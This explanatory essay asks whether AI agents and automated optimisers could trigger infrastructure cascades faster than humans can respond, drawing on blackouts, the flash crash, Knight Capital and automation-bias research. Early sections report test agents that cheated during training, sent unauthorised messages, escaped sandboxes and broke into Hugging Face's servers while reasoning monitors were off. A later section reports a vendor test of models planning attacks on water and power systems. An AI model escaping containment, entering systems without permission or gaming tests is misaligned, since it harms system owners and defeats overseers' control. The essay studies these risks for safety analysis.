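On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*). He was describing a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He said the warning applied unless companies devoted more time to safeguards (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*), and he cited the Hugging Face break-in as evidence.

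Vishal Misra, a professor of computing at Columbia University, thinks people are reading too much into the incidents. "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do," he says in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026). He thinks the agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it, and that the sandboxes' security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, likewise calls the Hugging Face case negligence.

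OpenAI's investigation supports much of this. It found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during training, which then reinforced them. OpenAI also believes that the unauthorised messages grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together. Misra's judgement of the sandboxes is harsher than the evidence supports, since OpenAI had tested them and the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. But OpenAI was not running its usual monitors of the models' written reasoning on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

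Even if Misra is right about all of this, the third premise is no weaker, because it concerns what agents can get into, whatever their reasons. An agent that enters a server because training rewarded similar behaviour has still gained access. His reply is a stronger objection to Amodei's forecast. If the break-ins happened because companies skipped ordinary precautions, taking those precautions should prevent most repeats.

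Some organisations can strengthen their security faster than others. OpenAI could pause its training runs and put its staff to work on security, but Ortutay reports that a water treatment system, a school or a hospital may need years to patch its software and build defences. If a leading AI company left its monitors off, a small water utility probably has worse gaps in its security.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, also objects to the forecast, because the best models need huge data centres and few other places could host a copy. This is a good reason to doubt that an agent could spread itself around the world, which would make an escaped system harder to shut down. But the need for data centres limits an agent's reach less, because an agent can control a machine without running on it. In July the agents' code ran on Hugging Face's servers, while OpenAI could halt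 the agents by stopping its own tests.

Taking over the whole internet, as in Amodei's forecast, would be very different from anything recorded so far. The agents got deep into one company and entered several others, and defenders at Hugging Face threw them out. But the premise requires only that an agent can get into one important system its owner never meant it to enter. This has already happened with ordinary computer systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

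### From servers to pumps

No incident disclosed by early December 2026 shows an AI agent using access it was not given to change physical equipment without a human attacker behind it. The agents in the cases above entered only systems that stored data or ran software.

Meanwhile, people were attacking equipment directly. Shortly before the wiki story broke, saboteurs in Germany fired conductive material at high-voltage lines near the Jänschwalde power station and temporarily shut down one of its generating units. Hours later, an attack on a substation near Cologne disconnected five units with a combined capacity of 4,200 megawatts, more than twice the largest switch the battery fleet could make. The wider electricity supply remained stable. *Machine* concludes that, at least for now, low-tech attackers can do much more real-world damage than AI agents.

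The absence of a physical case is only partly reassuring, because the agents in these incidents were looking for test answers, which are kept on web servers, and had little reason to try a plant's defences. Knowing how well they would do if they tried would be more informative.

*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports a test that covers part of this question. In October 2026, researchers at the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to plan attacks. Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90 per cent of attempts. Three others that the researchers also considered to be at the frontier did so in 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. Among models that anyone can download, the best non-American one succeeded in 36.2 per cent of attempts and the best American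 one in 5.2 per cent.

The models only had to plan attacks, not find the information themselves or carry out any of the steps. The researchers had asked for the plans, so the results don't show whether an agent would attack a plant unprompted. Frenos did not name the models, which makes it hard for outsiders to explain why the scores differ so much. Frenos also sells security, so its findings call for some caution. On the other hand, the researchers used a fairly simple setup, and Frenos's technology chief thinks a better one could have raised the scores. At the least, the results make it unwise to assume that industrial systems are too obscure for AI models to understand.

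An agent might also disrupt a plant without understanding it. Industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attempt to get in could interrupt a service. OpenAI's internal software service went down in July because so many agents were using it, though none of them needed it to fail. If Anthropic's research model had found a few old pump controllers among its 9,000 targets, the search alone might have caused trouble.

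The relevance of the incidents therefore depends on the equipment. A power station with a separate control network and protective relays that have no outside connection is a much harder target than anything the agents entered in 2026. The home batteries are much easier targets because they receive commands over the internet from the company's servers, with no separate plant network to cross. The agent that maintains the solver already has an account on those servers. If it gained access to the account that sends the commands, it could switch all 200,000 batteries without breaking into any of them.

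## How one change spreads through connected networks

A command to 200,000 home batteries goes only to one company's equipment, but the batteries disturb a frequency that everyone on the grid shares. The third premise can therefore hold without a break-in if a permitted change spreads to systems the program cannot access. Official investigations of large outages are the best evidence of how this happens because they often reconstruct the failure second by second.

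### Three routes

When part of a network fails, its load can shift onto neighbouring parts. Suppose three power lines each carry 300 megawatts into a city and can each carry 400. If one fails, the other two have to carry 450 each, so they soon fail as well. If each could carry 500, the failure would not spread. The outcome depends on spare capacity, which a cost-minimising program tends to use up.

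A network may also depend on another network. A water company needs electricity for its pumps, a power station may need water for cooling, and both need working phones to organise repairs. A failure in one network can spread to another without overloading anything, and it may take hours to do so, for example when a phone mast loses power and its backup battery later runs out.

Many sites may also fail together because they run the same software or the same settings. No failure passes from one site to the next, and a map of the pipes and wires would not show the connection. In the battery fleet, for example, one program switches the batteries in every home at once, however far apart the homes are.

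### How many failures follow from one

Small differences in spare capacity can matter a great deal. Suppose each failure causes on average *r* more, each of those causes *r* more, and so on. Counting the first one, the expected total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

as long as *r* is below 1. If *r* is 0.8, the expected total is 5 failures. If *r* is 0.95, it is 20. At 1 or above the sum has no limit, and above 1 a cascade may continue until there is nothing left to fail.

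The average is a poor guide to the size of a typical cascade. If the number of follow-on failures has a Poisson distribution, 39 per cent of cascades at *r* = 0.95 end with the first failure, and the average reaches 20 only because a few run into the hundreds. At *r* = 0.8, 45 per cent end with the first failure. An operator who mostly sees failures that don't spread would therefore struggle to tell whether her grid had an *r* of 0.8 or 0.95.

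During a real cascade, *r*, the average number of further failures each failure causes, rises as the remaining equipment gets busier and falls when a protective device isolates the fault. Shared software instead affects the number of initial failures, because it can make many sites fail at once. If 60 sites fail at the same moment and *r* stays at 0.8, the expected total is 300 failures, including the first 60.

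### Two networks that need each other

The best-known model of dependence between networks comes from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, published by Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues in 2010. The model has two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them, and pairs each station with one computer. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network.

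If some of the stations fail at random, their computers fail too, which cuts other computers off from the main cluster. Those computers then fail, and so do their stations. The damage passes back and forth between stations and computers until it stops or nothing is left.

On its own, a large random network in which each point has four links on average keeps a large connected cluster until 75 per cent of its points are removed. If it depends on a second network of the same kind, removing about 39 per cent of its points is enough to destroy both. As more points are removed, the working part of each network shrinks steadily to about 31 per cent of the whole, and then removing slightly more leaves almost nothing working.

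Power engineers object that a real grid behaves differently from the model. A town cut off from the main grid can keep its lights on if it has enough generators, whereas in the model it goes dark. A line with all its connections intact can still fail from overload, which the model leaves out. Communications can also help contain a cascade. Korkali and colleagues, in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), simulated a grid and its communications in more detail and found that closer coupling made the grid less vulnerable in all but the most extreme case they tried.

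The model is evidence that two networks that are each robust alone may be fragile together, and that testing them separately would not reveal this. Its 39 per cent figure is not a forecast for any real grid.

### The 2003 blackout

At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, stalled while processing an alarm and produced no more of them. The system had no alarm for this failure, so the operators assumed that no alarms meant no problems, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The stalled program moved to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. When computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08, the alarms still did not work, but the staff did not check this with the control room.

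Between 15:05 and 15:41 three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. None was carrying more than its emergency rating, and the first was carrying only 44 per cent of it. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Neighbouring grid operators rang to ask about the lines, but FirstEnergy's staff trusted their screens.

At 16:05:57 another major line disconnected, this time without a short circuit. The relay protecting it worked as designed. Relays of this type detect a fault by dividing voltage by current, because a short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, but a heavy overload can do the same. If the voltage drops by a fifth and the current doubles, for example, the ratio falls to 0.4 of its normal value, and the relay may treat the line as faulty.

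The same thing happened on line after line across Ohio and Michigan. At 16:10:38 northern Ohio lost its last major line to the east, and power for Cleveland and Detroit had to take a longer route around Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from about 300 megawatts to 3,700. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units had shut down, and the blackout covered an area with some 50 million people.

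The automation was an alarm program and relays that followed fixed rules, and none of it was optimising anything. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force does not attribute the blackout to the relays, but is certain that they greatly expanded and accelerated it. It thinks that without the relays, each overloaded line might have lasted as long as 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something.

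The spread stopped partly because the surges weakened with distance and the denser, higher-voltage networks to the south and west absorbed them. Relays, which had spread the blackout, also contained it by disconnecting the northeast from the rest of the eastern grid. Inside the disconnected area, most of New England had enough generation to meet its demand once automatic devices had cut off some customers, so it stayed on, a kind of survival that Buldyrev's model rules out.

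### Data centres leaving the grid in Virginia

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. Most faults on power lines are brief, so equipment at each end of a line usually reconnects it automatically. This fault was permanent, so the line reconnected and tripped again several times, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

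Many of the data centres nearby switch to backup power if the voltage dips three times within a minute, and stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and that about 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid at that point. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, from some 60 data centres according to Data Center Dynamics.

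Two fixed rules together caused this, and neither was optimising anything. It is sensible to reconnect a line automatically, and to switch to backup power when the supply looks unreliable. But the people who chose to reconnect the line repeatedly had not planned for nearby data centres that would switch to backup power after three disturbances. The data centres' rule resembles the battery program's objective in that it protects the owner's equipment but doesn't account for the grid.

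The spread stopped mainly because the grid could withstand the disturbance. Frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage rose by up to 7 per cent, and operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitor banks, which raise voltage. NERC says the voltage never threatened reliability, but warns that the risk will increase as data centres grow.

Two years later it happened again on a larger scale. On 22 July 2026 a badly tightened connection overheated on another 230-kilovolt line in Virginia, the line tripped and reconnected several times, and data centres began to disconnect from the grid. This time the first disconnections caused more. The loss of 2,970 megawatts of demand raised the voltage, and about a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect, according to preliminary findings in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer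 Event* (Wharton, 2026). The net drop was about 3,800 megawatts, the largest of its kind that PJM, the regional grid operator, has seen.

In the branching model, *r* was about 0.37 for that step (1,099 divided by 2,970). At the same ratio, a third wave of about 400 megawatts would have followed, but none appears in the timeline. Capacitor banks had begun to disconnect automatically because of the high voltage, and operators took further steps to lower it. Meanwhile, PJM's control centre cut generation to match the lower demand. Customers kept their power, and the data centres were back on the grid within half an hour.

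PJM reports that the chair of its operating committee said, "These data centers are too sensitive." Six days before the event, the US energy regulator had ordered NERC to write binding standards for data centres by the end of 2026. Those first standards will not set how large a voltage dip a data centre must tolerate. PJM expects rules on that in 2027.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The Iberian blackout was the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it. When a generator doing this disconnects, the voltage rises. If it rises far enough, other generators disconnect to prevent damage, and the voltage rises further.

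ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, gives the timing of the Iberian blackout on 28 April 2025. At 12:32:57, 355 megawatts of generation disconnected in Granada. Nineteen seconds later, 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, followed within a second by 928 megawatts across five provinces. By 12:33:21 the peninsula had lost its alternating-current connections to France and Morocco. More than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

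The automatic parts were the generators' protective devices, which follow fixed rules. Many had settings that broke the requirements or did not suit the grid, and Spain's normal voltage limit was close to the level at which generators disconnect. Many wind and solar plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they did nothing to correct the voltage. Spanish operators had equipment that lowers voltage, called shunt reactors, but they switched it by hand. About 58 per cent of it was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

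No optimiser appears in this sequence. The nearest thing to one is another factor ENTSO-E lists, which is that some generators had no limit on how fast they could change their output. When they moved to a new setpoint, the voltage shifted about as sharply as when operators switch equipment on or off. The battery program has the same fault, though in this sequence the fault was one contributor among many.

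Nothing stopped the failure from spreading through mainland Spain and Portugal. Automatic load shedding operated, but it is meant mainly for grids that are short of power, and disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage because it leaves the lines more lightly loaded. The spread stopped at the French border, where the lines to France disconnected. A small area of southwest France had a brief disruption, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe.

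### Amazon's empty address

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing from several regions of the world. One of its services, a database called DynamoDB, has an internet address in each region, and a directory translates that address into a list of working machines. A program called the Planner keeps writing new versions of the list, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, publish them. The copies work independently so that the others can carry on if one fails.

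AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how they collided in northern Virginia late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Another Enactor picked up a much newer plan, published it everywhere and began to delete old plans.
3. The delayed Enactor, relying on its out-of-date check, published its old plan over the new one.
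4. The clean-up recognised that plan as old and deleted it, which left the address with no machines behind it.

The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. From 11:48 pm, nothing could make a new connection to the database through its normal address. Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the record by 2:25 am.

The failure had already spread to services that depended on the database. One was the system that manages Amazon's physical servers, which uses the database to check in with each server every few minutes. Without those checks, it could not start new virtual machines. When the database came back, the system tried to re-register a huge number of servers at once. This took so long that registrations expired before they were complete and went back into the queue, which kept the system overloaded even though the original fault was gone.

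Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am they restricted incoming work and began restarting the management machines. New virtual machines could start again by 5:28, but many had no network settings yet because of a backlog. An automatic health check wrongly marked healthy equipment as failed and took it out of service, put it back on the next check, then removed it again. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic removals. The disruption ended at 2:20 pm, about fourteen and a half hours after it began.

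Whether this automation was optimising depends on how the term is defined. The Planner chooses how to share traffic among machines, and AWS says the automation helps distribute it efficiently. The Planner's choices were sound. The fault was in how other programs published and deleted them, so an engineer who examined only the objective and constraints would have found nothing wrong.

People stopped the spread, largely by slowing automatic processes down or turning them off. The design also helped, because virtual machines that were already running stayed up and customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies. However, for about an hour and a half, some customers of a data-analysis service in every AWS region could not run queries with their usual logins, because the software looked up their user groups in Virginia.

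As one of its remedies, AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer, which distributes traffic, can remove when health checks fail. This resembles the 200-megawatt limit on the battery fleet.

### What an optimiser would add

These cases show that a small local change can have effects far beyond its site, and that ordinary automation can spread such a change faster than people can follow. A sceptic could fairly say that they are evidence about connected networks and not about optimisers, because none began with a program pursuing the wrong objective.

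An optimiser could cause the first disturbance. The battery fleet's 2,000-megawatt switch is larger than the loss in Virginia in 2024 and almost the same size as the three disconnections that began the collapse in Spain, which totalled 2,010 megawatts. But Virginia lost about 3,800 megawatts in 2026 without a blackout, so size alone is a poor guide to the damage. PJM is part of a much larger grid and had room to respond, while Spain's voltage was already close to the point at which generators disconnect. The same switch might be harmless on most evenings but disastrous on an evening when the grid is already close to its limits.

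An optimiser could also make a network more fragile before a disturbance, by running it with smaller safety margins, or it could react to a disturbance that something else has started. The reaction might well help. When a power station fails and the price jumps, for example, a fleet of batteries that all discharge supplies power the grid needs. But the Iberian grid went from its first major disconnection to separation from its neighbours in 24 seconds, so a program that acts every five minutes would probably have done nothing to help or harm it in that time.

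### The outages of November 2026

Outages that happen together don't always have a common cause. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency all had failures, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

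Clusters like this happen by chance more often than people expect. If newsworthy outages occurred independently at an average of two a week, a week with five or more would happen two or three times a year. The rate is invented, but chance produces clusters at any rate. The 2003 and 2025 investigators could connect one failure to the next because they had timed records of each step. Nobody has published similar records for that week in November.

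AI may have contributed to the outages indirectly. It has been finding software flaws very quickly, organisations have been hurrying to fix them, and a hurried fix can break something. The US director of national intelligence gave a hurried fix as the reason for the National Security Agency's outage. If many organisations installed the same faulty fix on the same day, they would fail together, as the data centres did. But the agency's outage does not show that faulty fixes caused the others.

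### Shared AI models

A water company, a hospital and a grid operator may share no pipes or wires but use the same AI model. *SoK* argues that a single corrupted update could then affect all of them at once, and that older ways of mapping connections between infrastructures would miss this link. Relays without any AI amplified a disturbance in 2003, and *SoK* adds that AI systems meant to protect equipment might do the same.

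Suppose ten battery companies each miss their planned demand by about 200 megawatts, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined error is typically about 630 megawatts (200 × √10). If the errors all come from one AI model that the ten companies use to forecast prices, they add up to about 2,000 megawatts. Each company's own record looks the same in both cases, so no company could discover the problem by checking its own forecasts.

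*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how trading agents in an electricity market might begin to act alike even without sharing a model. A favourable weather forecast leads several agents to buy. The price rises a little, agents that follow trends buy as well, trade news sites report the rise, and agents that read the news buy more. The price stops reflecting what electricity costs to produce, until some shock makes it collapse. In another scenario, competing companies use pricing software from the same supplier, and the software learns to keep prices high without any agreement between them.

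The herding sequence is a hypothetical scenario, and Darius and colleagues call their method exploratory. They support it with research on energy markets, where traders followed one another more during extreme oil-price swings and crises. This makes herding plausible but does not show AI agents doing it on a power grid. They add that real agents might follow a trend only briefly. For the pricing scenario, they cite a simulation in which learning programs that set prices for car charging showed moderate signs of collusion, and a US lawsuit over software that allegedly helped landlords align their rents. Both concern overcharging, which is very different from a blackout.

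*SoK* says the evidence on how failures spread between systems is sparse, partly because such cascades are hard to observe. Of the 226 sources it kept for detailed study, it classed 157 as dealing with new abilities to attack or defend infrastructure, and only 23 as dealing with how failures spread. In its own example, which is invented, a grid operator's AI assistant picks up false information and recommends a dangerous switching action.

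The better evidence for hidden links comes from ordinary software. Many data centres in Virginia counted voltage dips in much the same way before disconnecting from the grid, and customers around the world depended on one login service. In both cases the people affected learned of the connection when it failed. An AI model that many companies use could plausibly create the same kind of link. Because most AI in infrastructure is still used only for advice, the link might first appear as many operators getting the same bad advice on the same day. The AI inventories that New York's utilities now have to file would be an easy way to look for such links, if they list the model and supplier behind each use.

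## Whether people can step in before the harm is done

In the 2025 blackout in Spain, only 24 seconds passed between the first major disconnection and the loss of the lines to France and Morocco, which was too little time for operators to stop it. In the 2003 blackout in Ohio, an hour passed between the first line failure and the rapid part of the cascade, but FirstEnergy's operators failed to stop it because they did not know they had a problem.

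The fourth premise, that the harm outruns human intervention, covers both cases. People can step in successfully only if

time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < intervention window

The window for stepping in starts at the first detectable sign of trouble, and it must be long enough for people to react and for their action to take effect. AI Impacts gives the example of a car, which keeps moving while the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes may not prevent a crash.

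Operators who respond too slowly need a different remedy from operators who have too little time to respond. Working alarms might have helped in Ohio, but they would not have given a Spanish operator time to connect equipment by hand.

### Three seconds in Britain

Suppose the battery fleet is in Britain and makes its 2,000-megawatt switch from discharging to charging all at once. If the grid's spinning machines store *E* megawatt-seconds of energy at Britain's normal frequency of 50 hertz, the frequency starts to fall at

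(power change × 50) / (2 × *E*) hertz per second

The 2 is there because a spinning mass's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so slowing it by 1 per cent releases about 2 per cent of that energy.

The grid operator NESO has been maintaining a minimum of 120,000 megawatt-seconds of inertia, according to the *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) from Ofgem, the energy regulator. At that minimum, a sudden 2,000-megawatt shortfall would make the frequency fall at 2,000 × 50 / (2 × 120,000), or about 0.42 hertz per second. Britain starts cutting off customers automatically at 48.8 hertz, the first of eight stages, according to Bell (2026) in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, an independent study for Ofgem. If nothing responds, the frequency would fall from 50 hertz to that level in about 2.9 seconds.

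The time people have to step in is due to get shorter. In May 2026 Ofgem approved a cut in the grid's minimum inertia to 110,000 megawatt-seconds and then, if a trial of at least ten weeks goes well, to 102,000. At 102,000, the same fall in frequency would take about 2.4 seconds.

This calculation leaves out a good deal, most importantly the automatic response from batteries and other equipment that NESO pays to react within moments of a drop in frequency. The grid's spinning machines also often hold more than the minimum energy. On 9 August 2019, when a drop in frequency led to power cuts for over a million customers, they held 210,000 megawatt-seconds, which would extend the 2.9 seconds to about 5.

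Other factors left out of the calculation would make the situation worse. NESO's own studies start from 49.85 hertz instead of 50, which would reduce the time to about 2.5 seconds. Bell also points out that the frequency differs slightly from place to place during a disturbance, and that protective devices may disconnect small generators when the frequency changes quickly, which would increase the shortage. None of these corrections would give a person enough time to notice an alarm, work out the cause and act.

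If the market sets prices in advance, people could spot the trouble before the frequency falls, because the plan that the program produces at six o'clock already contains the order to switch at eight. Someone who added up the plan for all 200,000 batteries would have two hours to object, compared with three seconds for someone watching the grid. But in this example, the people who watch the program and the people who watch the grid work for different organisations, and the company has little reason to send its plan to NESO unless a rule requires it.

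### The flash crash of May 2010

Financial markets have the best records of programs acting faster than the people who run them can respond. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 1,000 points in under five minutes and regained nearly all of it in the next fifteen. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary of their findings.

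Markets were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. The trouble centred on the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows an index of 500 large US companies. By 2:30 in the afternoon, the value of standing offers to buy it had fallen by more than half since the morning. Two minutes later, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", and it finished in 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, when the same company combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

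| Time (p.m.) | What happened | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company begins its sale | People, who chose the program and its target |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had bought many of the contracts, sell about 2,000 of them; the price falls by about 3% | Mostly programs |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders pass over 27,000 contracts back and forth; the price falls by another 1.7% | Programs |
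| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading for five seconds | The exchange's software |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies | Programs and people |
| From about 2:45 | Many trading firms' systems stop themselves, and prices of individual shares collapse | Programs stop; people begin to investigate |
| About 2:51 | The fund company's program stops selling | The program |
| About 3:00 | Most prices are back to normal | People, who have checked their data and returned to the market |

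The sale could speed itself up because the program's target was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. Suppose, to simplify, that the only trading is in contracts the program sells, and that each changes hands *m* times within a minute. The program's sales are then multiplied by 0.09 × *m* every minute. If *m* is more than about 11, the program keeps selling faster in response to volume it created. In the real market, the investigators found that the program did sell faster as volume rose, although buyers had arguably not absorbed what it had already sold.

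People began to assess the situation after the worst fall in the E-Mini was over. When their systems stopped, traders had to find out whether the prices were real or a data error, and whether exchanges would later cancel their trades. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold, so they could follow only a few securities. With so many buyers gone, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. By the time people understood enough to return, more than 20,000 trades had gone through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

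A full explanation took much longer. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the main ones to 30 September. In 2015 the US government also blamed a London trader, Navinder Sarao, for placing large orders that he did not intend to carry out. In *The Flash Crash* (2016), Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin examined the order records millisecond by millisecond and thought it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders had caused the crash. They supported the regulators' account, which attributed the crash to a large sale in an already unsettled market.

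The cause of the recovery in prices is less certain. The usual explanation is the five-second pause, but Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some trades had been reaching the market later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label these reports as late, and prices started to recover almost immediately. The researchers called this finding preliminary. Six years after the crash, experts could not say for certain whether the pause had worked.

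The flash crash supports the fourth premise on speed, since prices fell and began to recover before people understood why. It is weaker evidence on harm. Share indices ended the day down about 3 per cent, and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades after the market closed, whereas a grid operator cannot undo a blackout.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a trading firm that accounted for about a tenth of US share trading, had more time to step in but did worse. In late July 2012, a technician installing new software on eight servers missed one. That server still held a disused function called Power Peg, and the new software reused the signal that had once activated it. Power Peg had originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted them and never retested the rest of the function.

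According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August an internal system at Knight began sending staff e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

At 9:30 the eighth server began processing its share of the day's orders but could not detect when they were complete. Senior staff noticed almost at once that a very large shareholding was building up in one of the firm's accounts, but they could not quickly find out where it was coming from because the account mixed holdings from several sources. The monitoring program did not show the account's limit, raised no automatic alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy.

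Before they understood the problem, staff then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, about 45 minutes after the market opened, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million.

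The first detectable sign of trouble at Knight came 89 minutes before the first bad trade, so people had enough time to step in. The SEC thought that a second technician checking the installation, or a procedure for monitoring the e-mails, could have prevented the loss. A sceptic about the fourth premise can fairly treat Knight as an example of a badly run firm rather than as evidence that people are too slow.

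Knight's technology staff also wasted time looking for the cause of the fault while the system was still sending orders. The SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. With a rule to disconnect whenever holdings passed a certain size, they could have disconnected it within a minute or two and diagnosed the fault afterwards.

That shortcut works only where switching off is safe. A trading firm that stops sending orders keeps its unwanted shares but does not acquire more. During a shortage, switching off the battery fleet helps the grid if the fleet is charging, because it removes 1,000 megawatts of demand, but worsens the shortage if the fleet is discharging, because it removes 1,000 megawatts of supply. An operator has to know whether the fleet is charging or discharging before switching it off.

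### Watching a machine that is usually right

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people make poor supervisors of reliable machines. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including watching the automation and taking over when it fails, usually in abnormal and difficult conditions. Skills fade without practice, so operators who rarely run a plant by hand will be worse at it when they have to take over. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge mentions operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

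Bainbridge adds that even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. And if a company uses a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than people do, people cannot check those decisions as the computer makes them and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge based this argument on earlier research rather than a new experiment, but later experiments support much of it.

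In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how well people notice faults that an automatic system misses. Volunteers in a flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while the system watched for engine faults. They caught 82 per cent of the faults it missed when its reliability kept changing, but only 33 per cent when its reliability stayed constant. Volunteers who only had to watch for faults did well in both conditions. People in real control rooms usually have several jobs, so they may also miss faults when a system's reliability is constant.

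Too much trust can also lead people to ignore good evidence. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a simulated flying task in which some students had a mostly reliable computer aid and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to report an event, which happened six times, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted, students followed the bad advice about two thirds of the time, although they had learned that the instruments were always right.

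Research on automated cars gives some idea of how long people take to resume control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulated car travelling at 70 miles an hour. When asked to take over in a non-emergency, the drivers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. They would presumably hurry more in an emergency, but they only had to take hold of a familiar car on a road they could see, while a grid operator would have to work out what 200,000 batteries were doing.

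Students and ordinary drivers are imperfect substitutes for trained operators, who practise for emergencies and can lose their jobs over mistakes, so the percentages should not be applied directly to a control room. But all the experiments show that a person can be present without being ready to act.

### Approving an AI agent's requests

In a newer kind of supervision, an AI agent asks a person's permission before it acts. People who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying attention to what they approve.

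Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Just 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

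Adding human review to the automatic check would have helped very little. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6 per cent instead of 89.0. The testers mostly caught the same dangers as the check. If their refusals had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because fewer interruptions make its agents more useful. The testers also had nothing to lose, since they were working in a practice environment. A network engineer would probably read a command for a live substation more carefully, at least the first few times.

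People seem to pay more attention when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed but only 3 per cent of its individual requests. Some rejections may reflect users' preferences rather than any danger in the plan or request. Even so, a utility would probably benefit more from asking an operator to review an agent's plan for the day than from asking her to approve each of its 300 commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

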